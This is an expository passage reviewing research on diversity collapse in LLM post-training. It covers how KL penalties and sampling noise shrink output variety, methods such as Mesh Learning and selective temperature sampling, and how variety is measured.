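Huang, Xu and Li group solutions into strategies, which are sets that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. In their tests, these roughly matched recognisable methods of solving a problem. They prove that with a KL penalty in either direction, or a JS penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy if that strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β.

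How large the lead must be depends on the penalty. Let p be the best strategy's share under the reference model and ε the share that the optimum leaves to all the others. It is enough for the lead divided by β to reach

- ln( (1 − p)(1 − ε) / (p ε) ) under reverse KL
- (1 − p) / ε under forward KL

In the drinks example, tea reaches 99 percent when β falls to about 0.018 under reverse KL, but only when β falls to about 0.0014 under forward KL. The forward KL penalty can therefore be about 13 times weaker before the same collapse occurs.

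The theorem assumes that one strategy has a lasting lead. If algebra solves a problem in 90 percent of attempts and geometry in 60 percent, algebra has a lead of 0.3 in average reward, even though every correct answer scores 1. The method in *The Choice of Divergence* gives no reward on mastered problems, so no strategy has a lead there and the theorem doesn't apply. On harder problems the method has no penalty, so nothing in its objective directly resists concentration on one strategy.

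The theorem also has limited application to real runs because it treats each strategy's reward as fixed, an approximation that Huang, Xu and Li derive only for runs with far fewer updates than tokens in a response. In their experiments, accuracy eventually fell sharply with a KL penalty and with a JS penalty, but they give no separate result for forward KL.

Mesh Learning directly preserves the variety of strategies a model uses. Another model suggests four strategies for each problem, and the policy trains on attempts using all four. An added term then strengthens whichever strategies have gained least since the start of training. On the 2026 AIME competition, Mesh Learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B to 56.7 percent, compared with 43.3 percent for the best of the other training methods. Supplying the suggestions without the added term brought little or no improvement.

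#### Random drift

Variety can also shrink even when no strategy has an advantage over the others. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, attribute this to sampling noise. Each training update uses a limited number of samples, so the proportions of equally good answers shift at random, and over many updates these shifts lower entropy on average.

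Suppose two equally good answers each have a 50 percent chance, and a noisy update makes the split 60–40 in favour of one or the other. Neither answer gains on average, but entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 either way. If the next update moves the split to 70–30 or back to 50–50 with equal chance, the average entropy falls again, to 0.94. The general proof requires entropy to be concave along the path of each update, as it is here.

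In another experiment, Huang, Yan and colleagues gave every sampled answer the same penalty, so common answers received more punishment in total because they appeared more often. Entropy still fell on average. Sinha and colleagues had proposed that variety falls because common answers are reinforced more often, but this result means that can't be the only cause.

They propose a conditional KL penalty, which limits changes in the proportions among correct answers but lets the success rate rise. The earlier model solves a problem by algebra in 30 percent of attempts and by geometry in 2 percent, and fails in the rest. Removing all the failures while keeping the 15-to-1 ratio of algebra to geometry gives an ordinary KL divergence of 1.14, but a penalty on the proportions alone would be zero.

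### Changing the temperature token by token

A high temperature may be disastrous at only a few steps of a mathematical solution. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) therefore use what they call selective sampling, which samples at a high temperature only where it seems safe and takes the most likely token everywhere else.

They define the risk at each position as the drop in the chance of a correct final answer when the next token is sampled. In one example, a solution has reached the price of some football boots, and continuing with "20" leads to the right total while "30" leads to a wrong one. If the model samples "20" 60 percent of the time and "30" 40 percent, the risk is 0.4.

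To collect training data, the researchers took solutions that were correct when the model always chose its most likely token. At each position, they tried several likely alternatives, completed the solution from each one and checked the answer. They then trained a small linear classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal activations. Using it to decide between the two ways of choosing a token adds almost no delay.

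The potential gain from selective sampling is large when a solution has many risky positions. If there are ten, and high-temperature sampling makes a choice that ruins the solution 10 percent of the time at each one, only 35 percent of solutions avoid such an error. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of mathematics problems, selective sampling gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than the best standard method. The difference was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew at higher temperatures.

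This can recover alternatives that still have a reasonable probability under the trained model. Like any use of temperature, it can't do much for an answer that training has made extremely unlikely. It may also block some good alternatives, because if an unusual method is harder for the model to finish correctly, the classifier will learn to label its first step as risky. Labeling the risky positions requires a correct answer, which stories don't have. Verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, doesn't need one.

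### Is the recovered variety in content or in wording?

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, found that emotional arcs and story openings still collapsed after training designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that human preferences implicitly favour certain patterns, and that training exploits and amplifies this bias.

This matters because the tests of the methods above count variety in very different ways.

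| Method | Main measure of variety | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Different words, names, cities and jobs | 100 scored answers per prompt in the keyword test |
| DARLING | Answers that a classifier considers different | 28 comparisons for each group of eight answers |
| MoDA | Embedding distance | Five scored answers per prompt before training |
| Penalty on mastered problems | Pass@k | Eight attempts per problem before training |
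| Selective sampling | Different word sequences in correct answers | Many completions per training problem, little in use |

The results for DivPO on stories and for selective sampling mostly show variety in wording. Selective sampling may have produced new methods of solving problems, but different word sequences can't establish that. DARLING has the best evidence of varied content, because its classifier learned from human judgements of whether a second answer adds anything. Measuring wording can also understate variety. Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning made outputs more alike in syntax but preserved their variety of meaning.

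Even a good measure of content can miss a shared pattern. Almost any measure in the table would count a story about a lighthouse and a story about a railway as different, even if both open with the weather and end in a reconciliation. A method that rewards this difference does nothing to stop the model from reusing the same opening and ending in later stories.

Developers can reward variety in particular features of a story. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first gives a model more pretraining on creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning that rewards a group of stories for differing in genre, style, tone and names. This is closer to what readers notice, but it protects variety only in the features it rewards, which don't include emotional arcs or openings.

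Changing the training data could preserve variety without such a list. The Olmo 3 results suggest that broader SFT data helps. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* changes the pretraining data instead, pairing documents with descriptions of their content. The model learns how varied those descriptions are, and later training is designed to preserve that variety. Developers would have to plan for this before pretraining, so it is much more expensive than a new reward or sampling rule, and they could not add it to an existing chatbot without further pretraining.
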